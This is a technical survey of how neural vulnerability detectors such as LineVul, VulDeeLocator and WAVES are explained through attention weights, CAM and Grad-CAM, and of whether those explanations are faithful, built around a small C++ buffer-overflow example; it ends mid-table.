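# Explaining deep-learning vulnerability detectors: attention, activation maps and post-hoc explainers, and whether their explanations are faithful

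## Neural vulnerability detectors and what an explanation of one claims

A vulnerability is a software defect that lets an attacker, by supplying a particular input, break a security goal such as keeping data secret or a service running. Conventional tools search source code for such defects with hand-written rules. Flawfinder, one of the simplest, matches the code against a list of risky C functions such as `strcpy` and ranks the hits by risk. A neural vulnerability detector instead learns from pieces of code labelled "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Training adjusts the weights of a neural network until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. *VulDeePecker* (2018) describes its system as the first vulnerability detector built on deep learning. The idea spread quickly, and *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) counted 92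 papers from 2019 and 2020 alone that apply learning techniques to finding bugs.

A detector outputs one number. *Hunting for Truth*, by Ganz, Rall and colleagues, defines a detector as a function f that maps a piece of code x to P(vuln | x), the probability that x is vulnerable. The user sets a threshold, and code that scores above it counts as vulnerable. A lower threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms.

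A developer who gets a score of 0.93 for a 200-line function still doesn't know which lines to check. Explanation methods try to highlight the code that led to the score. The code the detector used may not be the code that contains the flaw, so a highlight can be wrong about either one.

### A buffer overflow in ten lines

The C++ function below contains one of the most common flaws in the research datasets. The function is modelled on a synthetic example in *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). NIST's *Juliet C/C++ 1.0 Test suite #25*, a public collection of test programs, contains cases with the same structure, in which a pointer is set to a small buffer and `memcpy` then copies too much data into it. The comments are for the reader, and a detector would get the code without them.

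```
 1  void save_record() {
 2      char source[100] = "sample text";
 3      char *data;
 4      int status;
 5      data = new char[50];           // fixing line
 6      memset(data, 0, 50);           // fixing line
 7      memcpy(data, source, 100);     // triggering line
 8      status = puts(data);
 9      delete[] data;
10  }
```

Line 5 reserves 50 bytes. Line 7 copies 100 bytes into that space, so the last 50 overwrite memory that the program may be using for something else. The patch changes only lines 5 and 6, replacing 50 with 100 in each.

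Line 7 is the triggering line, where the flaw takes effect and a memory checker would stop the program. Lines 5 and 6 are the fixing lines, which the patch changes in the vulnerable code. They differ from the triggering line because an overflow is a mismatch between the size reserved and the size copied, and a programmer can repair it by changing either size. Line 7 is unchanged in the patched version, where it is harmless. Cheng and colleagues observe more generally in their data that triggering lines occur in both vulnerable and safe code, while fixing lines differ between the two. A detector that gives the vulnerable and patched versions different scores must therefore be using line 5 or line 6, at least partly, because nothing else has changed.

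Fixing lines also partly reflect one programmer's choice. Line 6 is in the patch only so that the clearing step covers the whole buffer; changing line 5 alone would have removed the overflow. Another programmer might have cut the copy down to 50 bytes, which would have made line 7 both the triggering line and the fixing line. Black (2025) notes in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)* that a flaw can have several valid fixes, so one flawed program may have several repaired counterparts.

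In real code, the two can be further apart. *Hunting for Truth* describes a 2016 flaw in the XML library Libxml2. A counter in one function overflows on a very long string, a second function uses the resulting negative length to reserve memory, and a `memcpy` five lines later writes past the end of that memory. The patch inserts a two-line check that the length is not negative. It changes no existing line, so on a strict reading the vulnerable version has no fixing line.

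### What a detector reads

Detectors differ first in how they represent code. The simplest representation is the token sequence, in which line 7 becomes `memcpy`, `(`, `data` and so on. Because programmers can invent any number of names, the vocabulary becomes unmanageable. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to replace most names with symbols such as VAR1 and FUNC1 during preprocessing. This matters for explanations because a detector cannot learn anything from the word `status` if its input contains only VAR3.

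To build a program slice, a tool starts from a statement that often causes trouble, such as a library call, and keeps only the statements connected to it through shared data or through conditions that control whether it runs. A slice taken backwards from line 7 keeps lines 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 and drops `status`. Slices can also follow data across several functions, which a detector that reads one function at a time cannot do.

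A code graph represents the program as nodes, for statements or expressions, with edges between them. Syntax edges record how an expression breaks down into parts, control-flow edges record which statement can run after which, and data-flow edges connect the places that write a variable to the places that read it. In the running example, a data-flow edge for `data` runs from line 5 to line 7, directly connecting the two halves of the flaw. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) draw such an edge in *Are We Learning the Right Features?* to encode a very similar overflow. The best-known combined graph, the code property graph, merges the syntax tree with control flow and with the dependences between statements.

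Three families of neural network process these inputs. Recurrent networks, the oldest, read the tokens in order and update a running state at each one. The usual variants are the LSTM and the lighter GRU, often run in both directions. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the weakness of recurrent networks is that two related statements can be far apart in the sequence with nothing to mark the connection.

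Graph neural networks use the edges through message passing. Each node starts with a vector that encodes its own piece of code, and in every round the network combines that vector with those of the node's neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, the network merges the vectors of all nodes into one score. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) reports six rounds for the detector Devign and eight for ReVeal. By the last round, the vector at line 7 also carries information from line 5, so a high relevance score on one node need not mean that the code at that node mattered by itself.

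Transformers, the third family, also take tokens as input, but they compute attention weights from each token to all the others, so they can relate tokens that are far apart in the text. Developers usually take a transformer already trained on a large body of code and train it further on labelled functions.

The table lists detectors that recur in the research on explanations. All but the last come from the overview by Cheng and colleagues.

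| Detector | Input | Unit of code | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenLSTM | tokens | function | LSTM |
| VulDeePecker | tokens | slice | LSTM |
| SySeVR | tokens | slice | GRU |
| DeepWukong | dependence graph | slice | graph network |
| IVDetect | dependence graph | function | graph network |
| Devign | syntax, control-flow, data-flow and token-order edges | function | graph network with a convolutional layer |
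| ReVeal | code property graph | function | graph network |
| LineVul | tokens | function | transformer |

### Where the labels come from

Training rewards a detector only for matching the labels, so the detector can learn any feature that helps predict them, whether or not it relates to security. Researchers call a feature an artefact if it predicts the label in the dataset but plays no part in the flaw. How likely a detector is to learn artefacts depends a good deal on who or what produced the labels.

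SARD, which the US standards institute NIST has maintained since 2005, contains over 450,000 programs. Black reports that most are synthetic and run to a page or two. People or generator programs inserted the flaws deliberately, so the type and location of almost every flaw are recorded, and many flawed programs have a repaired version. This makes SARD well suited to checking whether an explanation identifies the flaw, but its programs are less realistic than production code. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, complain that some synthetic programs even contain the words "good" and "bad" in the code, an obvious artefact.

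The other relevant datasets use real code and derive labels from patches. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. Researchers collect commits (recorded changes to a code base) that fix known vulnerabilities. They label the old version of each changed function "vulnerable" and the new version "not vulnerable". They also label functions that the commit didn't change "not vulnerable".

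Fan, Li and colleagues built Big-Vul this way from 348 open-source projects and described it in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (2020). Some papers call Big-Vul the Fan dataset. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counts 11,823 vulnerable functions in it and 253,096 others. Big-Vul also has labels for individual lines. *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (2025) counts 44,603 of these labels, or just under four per vulnerable function.

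Devign and ReVeal are names of datasets as well as detectors. For the Devign dataset, Zhou and colleagues searched the histories of the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg for commits with security-related keywords, and a team of four judged by hand which ones fixed a vulnerability. The labelling took about 600 hours of work and yielded 58,965 functions, nearly half of them vulnerable, though only the FFmpeg and QEMU parts are in general use. Chakraborty and colleagues thought that balance was unrealistic and built ReVeal from the security patches of Chromium and Debian. *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models* (2026) counts 2,240 vulnerable functions among the 22,734 in ReVeal.

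The recipe is weak because it assumes that a security patch changes only vulnerable functions. Programmers often tidy other code in the same patch, and they adjust the callers of a function whose behaviour has changed. Ding and colleagues had three annotators examine 50 randomly chosen functions labelled vulnerable in a version of the Devign dataset, and only 24% were. For Big-Vul they quote an earlier estimate of 25%. With a sample of 50, the Devign figure could easily be off by about 12 percentage points, but even then well under half of the vulnerable labels would be correct. Zhou's team had judged commits by hand, but this did not help much because many of the commits did not fix a vulnerability and every function in an accepted commit inherited its label.

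Such labels cause two problems for explanations. A detector trained on them may learn to recognize code that tends to get edited. And when a researcher compares an explanation with the "vulnerable lines" of a function, the function may not contain a flaw at all.

Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset in response. They label a function vulnerable if it is the only function the fixing commit changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability singles it out. In their own checks, the labels were right 86% of the time under the first rule and 92% under the second. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others. A subset of 5,480 pairs matches a vulnerable function with its patched version, as in the running example. Researchers are also starting to use language models to clean datasets. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large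 Language Models* (2025) describes CleanVul, a dataset for which a model rates how likely each change is to be a real fix, on a scale from 0 to 4.

Line labels are scarcer than function labels. SARD marks triggering lines but not fixing lines, which Cheng and colleagues had to add with their own script. Big-Vul records fixes but not triggering lines, so researchers treat the lines a patch deleted as vulnerable, and some also include lines that depend on them. Devign and ReVeal label only whole functions.

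### Detection in 2026

Trained classifiers of this kind remain in use alongside newer approaches. *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025) trained a new graph detector on ReVeal, and in January 2026 *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models* trained a newer type of sequence network on the same data. Large language models, which are general-purpose systems, can also classify a function and write out reasons in ordinary English. Some detection systems now also search a knowledge base for relevant entries before classifying a function, and *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compared several of these on the PrimeVul pairs. A classifier with a single output cannot write out reasons, so its users need an explanation method to learn anything beyond the score.

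### What an explanation consists of

*Hunting for Truth* defines an explanation method as one that takes a piece of code and the detector's output for it and returns a heatmap, which assigns a relevance score to each part of the code. The parts may be tokens, lines, or the nodes and edges of a code graph. For the running example, a method might give 0.5 to line 7, 0.3 to line 5 and divide the rest among the other lines (these numbers are invented). Some methods also produce negative scores for code that pushed the detector towards "not vulnerable". Users mostly look at the top k parts, the few with the highest scores.

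People read code by the line, so researchers usually convert scores for tokens or nodes into scores for lines. If they add up the scores of all tokens on a line, a long line can outrank a short one because it has more tokens.

A heatmap also explains little. At most, it indicates that the highlighted parts of the input affected the detector's score for that input. If lines 5 and 7 are highlighted, the programmer still has to work out that one reserves fewer bytes than the other copies.

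A local explanation covers one prediction on one piece of code, like the imagined scores above. An aggregated explanation summarises many local ones to describe the detector as a whole, for instance by counting how often `memcpy` appears in the top k across thousands of functions. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering*, Cao, Sun and colleagues use the wider term "global", which also covers models, such as decision trees, whose complete rules a person can read.

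Methods also differ in where their scores come from. Some use quantities inside the network. A transformer computes attention weights as part of every prediction, and an activation map shows how strongly the last layers respond to each part of the code. Post-hoc explainers are separate procedures applied to a trained detector, for example deleting tokens and measuring how the detector's output changes, or tracing that output back through the network to the input. The distinction is not always clear. Grad-CAM, a popular kind of activation map, uses internal activations but needs an extra calculation after the prediction, and it would count as post-hoc under the definitions of Cao and colleagues.

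### Faithfulness and veracity

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the detector used. Veracity, a term from *Hunting for Truth*, is the degree to which the highlighted code belongs to the real flaw, regardless of what the detector used. Cheng and colleagues make much the same distinction, using the terms "descriptive accuracy" and "relevancy".

Suppose a transformer that reads raw variable names is trained on a dataset where, by accident, vulnerable functions often declare a variable called `status` and safe ones seldom do. It gives `save_record` a high score because of the name `status`. An explanation that highlights `status` in lines 4 and 8 is then faithful, but it has no veracity, because renaming the variable would not remove the overflow. This example is invented, but Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that existing detectors often learned variable and function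 names instead of the causes of vulnerabilities.

A different explainer applied to the same detector might highlight line 7, which would lead a programmer to the overflow within a minute. This explanation would have high veracity but be unfaithful, because line 7 contributed nothing to the score. A text search for `memcpy` would highlight the same line without using the detector, so highlighting the flaw is weak evidence about what a detector has learned.

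The two can also coincide by chance. If the telltale name had been `data`, a faithful explainer would have highlighted every line that contains it, including lines 5, 6 and 7. Anyone who checked that explanation line by line against the labels would conclude that it had found the flaw, and might also conclude that the detector understands buffer sizes. The patched version would reveal the mistake, because it contains the same name and would get the same high score.

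Which property matters more depends on the user. *Hunting for Truth* argues for veracity, and that seems right for an analyst who has to repair code under time pressure. Someone deciding whether to trust the detector on next month's code needs faithfulness, and would most want to know about `status`. The difference is clearest with false alarms. Veracity can't be measured on a function that has no flaw, and Cheng and colleagues test explainers only on vulnerable functions that the detector caught. But a faithful explanation of a false alarm would be useful, because it would show what triggered the detector.

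Veracity is easier to check than faithfulness. To check veracity, researchers can, at least in principle, compare the explanation with a labelled line, a patch, or an input that crashes the program. They have no independent record of what a network with millions of weights used to reach its score, so they have to infer faithfulness from how the score changes when they alter the code or the network.

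## Attention weights and other scores built into the detector

Attention weights are the best-known scores that a detector computes while making a prediction, and LineVul uses them to rank the lines of a function. Other detectors score each line first and then calculate the prediction for the whole function from those scores. The prediction depends far more directly on these line scores than on attention weights, so a high score means something different in each case.

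### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. In every layer it multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: the query, the key and the value. It then computes

`Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V`

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row, and d_k is the length of a key. For each ordered pair of tokens, QKᵀ contains the dot product of the first token's query with the second's key. Dividing by √d_k keeps these numbers from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight in row i and column j is the attention from token i to token j, and it sets how much of token j's value goes into the update of token i.

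Suppose `memcpy` in line 7 of the running example attends to only three tokens, `100`, `data` and `;`, and its scaled dot products with them are 2, 1 and 0 (invented numbers). Softmax raises e to each of these, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their sum to get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The update for `memcpy` is therefore 0.67 times the value vector of `100`, plus 0.24 times that of `data`, plus 0.09 times that of `;`.

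Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel with different matrices, and each parallel copy is called a head. LineVul builds on CodeBERT, a transformer pre-trained on code, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At the maximum input length of 512 tokens, one prediction involves about 38 million attention weights, so any explanation based on them has to condense them.

### How LineVul ranks lines

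Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, trained CodeBERT further on Big-Vul with function labels alone. Nothing in the training rewarded the network for putting attention on flawed lines. To locate a flaw, LineVul reuses the weights from the prediction:

1. The network scores the function. If the score is above 0.5, LineVul keeps the attention weights and continues.
2. For each token, it adds up the attention that the token receives from all tokens, over all heads.
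3. It splits the function at the line breaks and adds up the token scores on each line.
4. It sorts the lines from the highest total to the lowest.

The sum in step 2 has to run over incoming attention. A token's outgoing weights add up to 1 in every head, so summing those would give all tokens the same score. (Taken literally, the formula in Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, does sum the outgoing weights. They presumably meant the incoming ones.)

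The two papers also disagree about which layers LineVul uses. Fu and Tantithamthavorn write that they combine the scores from all 12 layers, while Pintore and colleagues state that LineVul uses only the first. The difference matters because the token vectors entering the first layer don't yet contain information from other tokens, so the dot product for a pair depends only on the two tokens and their positions. If LineVul used only that layer, the vulnerable and patched versions of `save_record` would differ only through the replaced numbers in lines 5 and 6, and line 7 would probably receive much the same attention in both, whether or not it overflows the buffer.

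Step 3 favours long lines. If one line has twelve tokens that score 0.01 each and another has two that score 0.05 each, the totals are 0.12 and 0.10, so the longer line ranks higher even though each of its tokens received a fifth as much attention. Rare names make this worse because CodeBERT's tokenizer splits them into pieces. Fu and Tantithamthavorn's example, `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, becomes eight tokens, so it adds eight scores to its line's total, while a short common name would add one. Averaging the scores would remove this advantage, but a line consisting of a single high-scoring bracket could then rank first.

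The ranking also only compares lines within the same function. In each head, the attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the total over the whole function depends only on its length, and a harmless function has a top-ranked line just as a vulnerable one does. The weights also have no sign, so code that pushed the detector towards "not vulnerable" can receive as much attention as code that pushed it towards "vulnerable".

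Code beyond the 512-token limit gets no score. Pintore and colleagues had to truncate 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in their Big-Vul test, so the flawed line in any of those functions could be in the part they cut.

### One prediction or the whole detector?

LineVul's attention rankings are local explanations. The network computes the queries and keys from the function being classified, and Fu and Tantithamthavorn take the attention matrix from the prediction on that function, so different functions give different matrices and rankings. This procedure doesn't fit the description in *Coca*, where Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) classify LineVul's explanation as global. They argue that it is "derived from the training data" and so may not be accurate for a particular decision.

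The matrices that produce the queries and keys come from training, but so does every other weight in the detector. By that standard, any explanation of a neural network would be global. Cao and colleagues seem to have combined two separate distinctions, global versus local and built-in versus post-hoc, since they define global methods as those that use the explainability built into an architecture. A built-in score can be local. Their worry that the ranking may misrepresent an individual decision is still reasonable, but because of how attention works, not because of the training data.

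### LineVul's results on Big-Vul

Fu and Tantithamthavorn tested LineVul's ranking in 2022 on the vulnerable functions it had detected, using the lines marked in Big-Vul as the correct answers. In 65% of the functions, at least one of those lines was in the top ten. Five post-hoc explainers applied to the same network reached 52% to 58%, and the conventional tool Cppcheck reached 15%. In the median function, a reader following LineVul's ranking would read one harmless line before the first flawed one, compared with three or four for the post-hoc explainers.

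The top-ten figure is limited evidence that the ranking is good. About 17% of the vulnerable functions in the dataset have fewer than ten lines, so any ranking succeeds on them. The comparison also has no random baseline. In a 40-line function with three flawed lines, a share close to the dataset's median of 7%, a random order would put at least one flawed line in the top ten 59% of the time. The median of one harmless line ranked above the first flawed one is better evidence, since a random order of those 40 lines would typically give eight.

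Fu and Tantithamthavorn also imagined an analyst who reads through the whole test set, starting with the functions the detector rates most likely to be vulnerable and reading the lines within each function in the order LineVul ranks them. The analyst would find a fifth of all flawed lines after reading 0.75% of the code, or about 3,800 lines. With the next best explainer, the analyst would have to read 1.06%. Much of that efficiency comes from how well the detector picks out vulnerable functions, an advantage all the explainers in the comparison share.

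*Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later reported lower figures for a version of LineVul without pre-training. Pre-training had helped LineVul enormously on Big-Vul but made no significant difference on two other datasets, and the researchers suspected that test data had leaked into it. On Big-Vul, the version without pre-training ranked a flawed statement first in only 0.5% of functions and had one in the top five in 37.5%. On CVEfixes, another dataset built from patches, the figures were 22.1% and 58.5%. A rate of 0.5% is well below chance, so the ranking must have put some kind of harmless line first almost every time. Ranking by attention can therefore fail badly even on the benchmark where it had earlier scored well. However, this version was a weaker detector than the original, and the result doesn't show how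 the pre-trained LineVul would perform on clean data.

All these figures measure veracity and leave the faithfulness of the ranking open.

### Attention over paths in the syntax tree

*Multi-context Attention Fusion Neural Network for Software Vulnerability Identification* (Tanwar, Manikandan and colleagues, 2021) applies attention to paths through the syntax tree instead of to tokens. Each path runs from one leaf to another, for instance from the name `scanf` up to the enclosing function and down to the return type `void`. An encoder turns the paths into vectors, and a decoder compares them with two learned queries, one for "vulnerable" and one for "not vulnerable". The softmax of these comparisons gives two sets of weights over the paths, one for each class. To explain a prediction, the method takes the weights for the predicted class and passes them from the paths to the nodes on them,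 and then from the nodes to lines of code. It colours the lines red, orange or yellow.

These weights have two advantages over LineVul's. They are class-specific, and they are closer to the output because they come from the last step that combines information from different parts of the code. But a path can span many lines, and a line can collect weight simply because it lies on many paths. The encoder's recurrent and convolutional networks also mix neighbouring paths before the decoder weighs them.

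The evidence that the colours mark the right lines is thin. Tanwar and colleagues trained the detector on one type of flaw in the Juliet collection, unchecked return values, and it reached an F1 score of 98.4% on 259 validation samples. To support the explanations, they show one example, in which the unchecked call to `scanf` is red, and report that they inspected several more samples.

### Detectors that calculate the verdict from line scores

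*VulDeeLocator* (2020) also uses the word attention, but with a different meaning. The detector analyzes slices of a program's compiler-generated intermediate code. A recurrent network processes each slice in both directions and outputs one number per token. During training, an extra layer multiplies these outputs by 1 for tokens on lines with a known flaw and by 0 for all other tokens. In slices without a flaw, it multiplies all outputs by 1. The network then averages the κ largest results, where κ is a small number chosen in advance, and compares the average with the slice's label.

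The "attention" in VulDeeLocator is a mask made from line labels, with no queries, keys or softmax. It exists only during training, because new code has no such labels. When the detector examines a new slice, it averages the κ largest token outputs on each line and reports every line whose average exceeds a threshold. A slice with at least one such line counts as vulnerable. This averaging largely avoids the length effect. With κ = 2, the line with twelve tokens at 0.01 would score 0.01, and the line with two tokens at 0.05 would score 0.05.

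Because of the mask, the harmless lines in a vulnerable slice contribute nothing to the training output, so the network gets no direct signal to score them low. It can learn to do so only from slices without a flaw. The method also needs line labels, which are scarce outside synthetic data, as discussed in the previous section.

Gu and colleagues avoid line labels by means of multiple-instance learning, a technique for training data in which only groups of items have labels. Their detector, WAVES, treats a function as a group of statements. If y₁ to yₙ are the unknown labels of the statements, with 1 for flawed and 0 for harmless, the label of the function is

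`Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ)`

A function is vulnerable if any of its statements is. WAVES runs the function through a transformer, then takes both the maximum in each dimension and the mean of the final token vectors in each statement. Two classifiers score the results, and a weighted sum of their outputs is the statement's score. During training, WAVES ranks the statements by their current scores and gives the top k the label of the whole function, with k set to 1, 3 or 5. Many of these provisional labels are wrong at first. Training on safe functions gradually lowers the scores of ordinary harmless statements, and Gu and colleagues expect the flawed ones to remain at the top.

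This reasoning depends on the function labels being correct. If a function is labelled vulnerable but contains no flaw, training still pushes up the scores of k harmless statements. Such functions may be the majority of those labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul.

WAVES nevertheless ranked a flawed statement first in 28.3% of functions on Big-Vul and 32.2% on CVEfixes, ahead of the reduced LineVul on both. When it flagged statements as flawed instead of ranking them, only 18.3% of the flagged statements on Big-Vul and 7.8% on CVEfixes were correct. Gu and colleagues recommend using the ranking.

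### Which scores the verdict depends on

In VulDeeLocator and WAVES, a fixed rule derives the verdict from the line scores. If every score fell below the threshold, the verdict would be "not vulnerable". The scores are faithful by construction in this narrow sense.

LineVul adds up its line scores after the network has finished, and the classifier never receives them. Changing the ordering in step 4 to alphabetical would therefore leave every verdict the same. The individual attention weights are part of the network's calculation, but only in combination with the value vectors and the later layers.

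Yet even a score that determines the verdict can mislead about where the evidence came from, because both VulDeeLocator and WAVES mix information between lines before scoring them. Classical multiple-instance learning assumes that the items in a group are independent, but Gu and colleagues drop that assumption because a statement is often dangerous only in combination with others. After this mixing, the network can place the evidence of an overflow in any statement's vector. A high score for line 7 may rest on the number 50 in line 5, or on the name `status` in line 4 if the network has learned that artefact and carried it into line 7's vector.

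### Is attention an explanation?

Three properties of attention make it doubtful that a token with a high weight matters to the output. First, the weights leave out the value vectors. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 in the dimension that affects the verdict, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. Their contributions are 0.06 and 0.40, so the second token contributes nearly seven times as much despite its lower weight. If its value were −2, it would push the verdict the other way with the same weight.

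Attention layers also mix information between positions. After a few layers, the vector at the position of a semicolon can contain information from the whole function, so a large weight on that position in layer 12 is weak evidence about the semicolon itself. Fu and Tantithamthavorn describe adding up the weights of all layers. This combines early-layer weights, which still concern individual tokens, with late-layer weights, which don't, as if they measured the same thing.

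Finally, different attention weights can produce the same output. If two tokens have identical value vectors, for example, attention can shift from one to the other with no effect. Each head in CodeBERT combines up to 512 value vectors of only 64 numbers each, so for long inputs there are always many ways to change a token's weights without changing the head's output for that token.

In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on English text and found that the weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients. For each input, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. They argued that if two very different sets of weights are compatible with the same prediction, neither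 can be presented as the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. Their main objection was that attention weights can't be set freely for each input. Training produces the weights together with the parts of the network that use them, so finding an artificial set of weights that gives the same output does not show that a trained network would ever compute it. They therefore trained complete networks to match the original predictions with different attention, which proved harder. They also fixed all weights to be equal and found that accuracy hardly dropped on some of the tasks. Attention contributes little to the predictions on those tasks, so experiments there can't show whether it explains them. Finally, they questioned Jain and Wallace's criterion for an explanation. If an explanation only has to be one plausible account of a decision,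 the existence of another account does not refute it.

That last reply gives LineVul limited support. A programmer looking for a flaw may be content with one plausible account, but that account need not be faithful. Fu and Tantithamthavorn cite both papers and say that their approach agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter's findings, but their evidence is the comparison between line rankings and patches. They did not try LineVul with equal weights or train a second LineVul with different attention, either of which would have tested faithfulness more directly.

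The 2019 experiments also used networks with a single attention layer, while CodeBERT, the model underlying LineVul, has 144 heads in 12 layers. Mixing is therefore a bigger problem for LineVul than for the networks in the original dispute. More recently, researchers working on code have tended to treat raw attention with caution. Pintore and colleagues warn that code syntax and token position can bias it. They test it alongside attention-aware relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers. They also found that attention from the first layer generally agreed better with the labelled lines than attention from the last, so a user's choice of layer changes the explanation even though the prediction stays the same. Ganz and colleagues describe LineVul as having an attention layer trained jointly for line-level explanations, but its attention weights were not trained to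 provide explanations.

### The missed flaw at line 70

In *If LLMs Would Just Look*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) inserted a flaw at line 70 of a program with no known flaw, then asked a general-purpose language model which line was vulnerable. The model answered with lines 18, 82 and 92. Those three lines had received more attention than the others, and line 70 had received little. In this example, attention matched the model's answer but did not help locate the flaw.

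Li and colleagues then added an instruction to pay attention to line 70. The attention on that line rose sharply and the model identified the flaw. When they gave the same instruction with the original program, attention rose much less and the model did not report a flaw there. The extra attention may not have caused the correct answer, because the instruction changed the prompt and with it everything the model computed. Testing whether it did would require an experiment that changed only the attention weights. The observation also comes from a single program.

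They built a tool called LOVA on this difference. It prompts the model to focus on each line of a program in turn and records how the attention changes. It uses the attention from the last token of the prompt, from which the model generates its answer, and keeps the layers separate. A second network, trained on examples of flawed and harmless lines, then judges from these changes whether each line is vulnerable. Li and colleagues report F1 scores up to 5.3 times those of other ways of prompting a language model. The work has since been published in a journal as *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Localization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). LOVA assumes that the program contains at least one flaw and only has to find it. Because the second network learns from labelled lines which changes in attention go with flaws, its output is a prediction of where the flaw lies,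 not an account of how the language model reached an answer.

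## Activation maps: CAM and Grad-CAM on code

Attention weights exist only in detectors with attention layers. Activation maps come from convolutional networks, which researchers developed mainly for images and later applied to code. An activation map takes the values that one of the last layers computes for each position in the input and weights them by their effect on the detector's score. Unlike the attention ranking, it therefore takes into account whether a value pushes the detector towards "vulnerable" or away from it.

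### Feature maps over tokens

A convolutional network slides small filters along the input. At each position, a filter takes a fixed number of neighbouring tokens, multiplies the numbers in their vectors by learned weights and adds up the results. The network then sets negative sums to zero, an operation called ReLU. The resulting list of numbers, one per position, is the filter's feature map. Its values are high where the code resembles the pattern the filter has learned.

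*Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning* (Russell, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses 512 filters, each nine tokens wide. The system splits numbers into digits, so line 7 of the running example, `memcpy(data, source, 100);`, becomes 11 tokens. The 50 in line 5 and the 100 in line 7 are about 20 tokens apart, so no filter covers both. One filter can respond to the small allocation and another to the large copy, but only later layers can combine the two, so a feature map can locate either one but not the mismatch between them.

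Functions differ in length, so the network next reduces each map to a single number. This step, called pooling, takes the map's average, sum or maximum. The remaining layers turn the pooled numbers into the detector's score.

### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map, or CAM, for image networks. Let A_k(i) be the value of feature map k at position i. If pooling adds up each map and a single final layer multiplies the totals by weights w_k, the score before its conversion to a probability is

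`S = Σ_k w_k Σ_i A_k(i)`

(leaving out a constant). The order of the two sums makes no difference, so

`S = Σ_i M(i), with M(i) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i)`

M is the class activation map. Its values add up to the score, so M(i) is exactly how much position i contributes to the score.

Suppose a piece of code has three positions and the network has two feature maps, (1, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 1), with final weights 0.5 and −0.2. The first position gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, the second gets 1.5 and the third gets −0.2, which add up to 1.4. Pooling first gives the same result, because the maps sum to 4 and 3, and 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

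The derivation requires sum or average pooling followed directly by one output layer. With a hidden layer in between, a feature map no longer has a single weight, and with maximum pooling the order of the two sums can't be swapped. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues removed the extra layers from three well-known image networks and retrained them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They also preferred average to maximum pooling, because under maximum pooling only the strongest position in each map affects the score, so training does little to make the network respond to the rest of an object.

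### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction on the architecture by replacing the final weights with gradients. The gradient ∂y/∂A_k(i) is the rate at which the score y changes when the value of map k at position i changes slightly. Grad-CAM has four steps:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and compute the gradient for every position in every map.
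2. Average the gradients over each map to get its weight, `α_k = (1/n) Σ_i ∂y/∂A_k(i)`, where n is the number of positions.
3. Add up the weighted maps, `Σ_k α_k A_k(i)`.
4. Set negative results to zero.

In a network that meets CAM's condition, the gradient at every position of map k is w_k, so the average is also w_k and the two methods agree up to step 4. The example again gives (0.1, 1.5, −0.2), which Grad-CAM shows as (0.1, 1.5, 0).

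Selvaraju and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM maps can reveal when a network relies on an artefact of its training data. They trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, and the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. They also tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 images and recording how the network's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the Grad-CAM maps. That is weak, although among the methods they compared, only their own sharper variant of Grad-CAM did better.

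### What averaging the gradients does

One cause of unfaithful maps is the averaging in step 2. Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that it can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. This is easy to see with maximum pooling.

If the network instead keeps only the maximum of each of the same two feature maps and multiplies the maxima by 1.5 and −0.6, the score is 1.5 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.3. The gradients are (0, 1.5, 0) for the first map and (−0.6, 0, 0) for the second, because only the value at the maximum's position affects the score. Their averages are 0.5 and −0.2, the same weights as before, so Grad-CAM produces the same map even though the two networks work quite differently.

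| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
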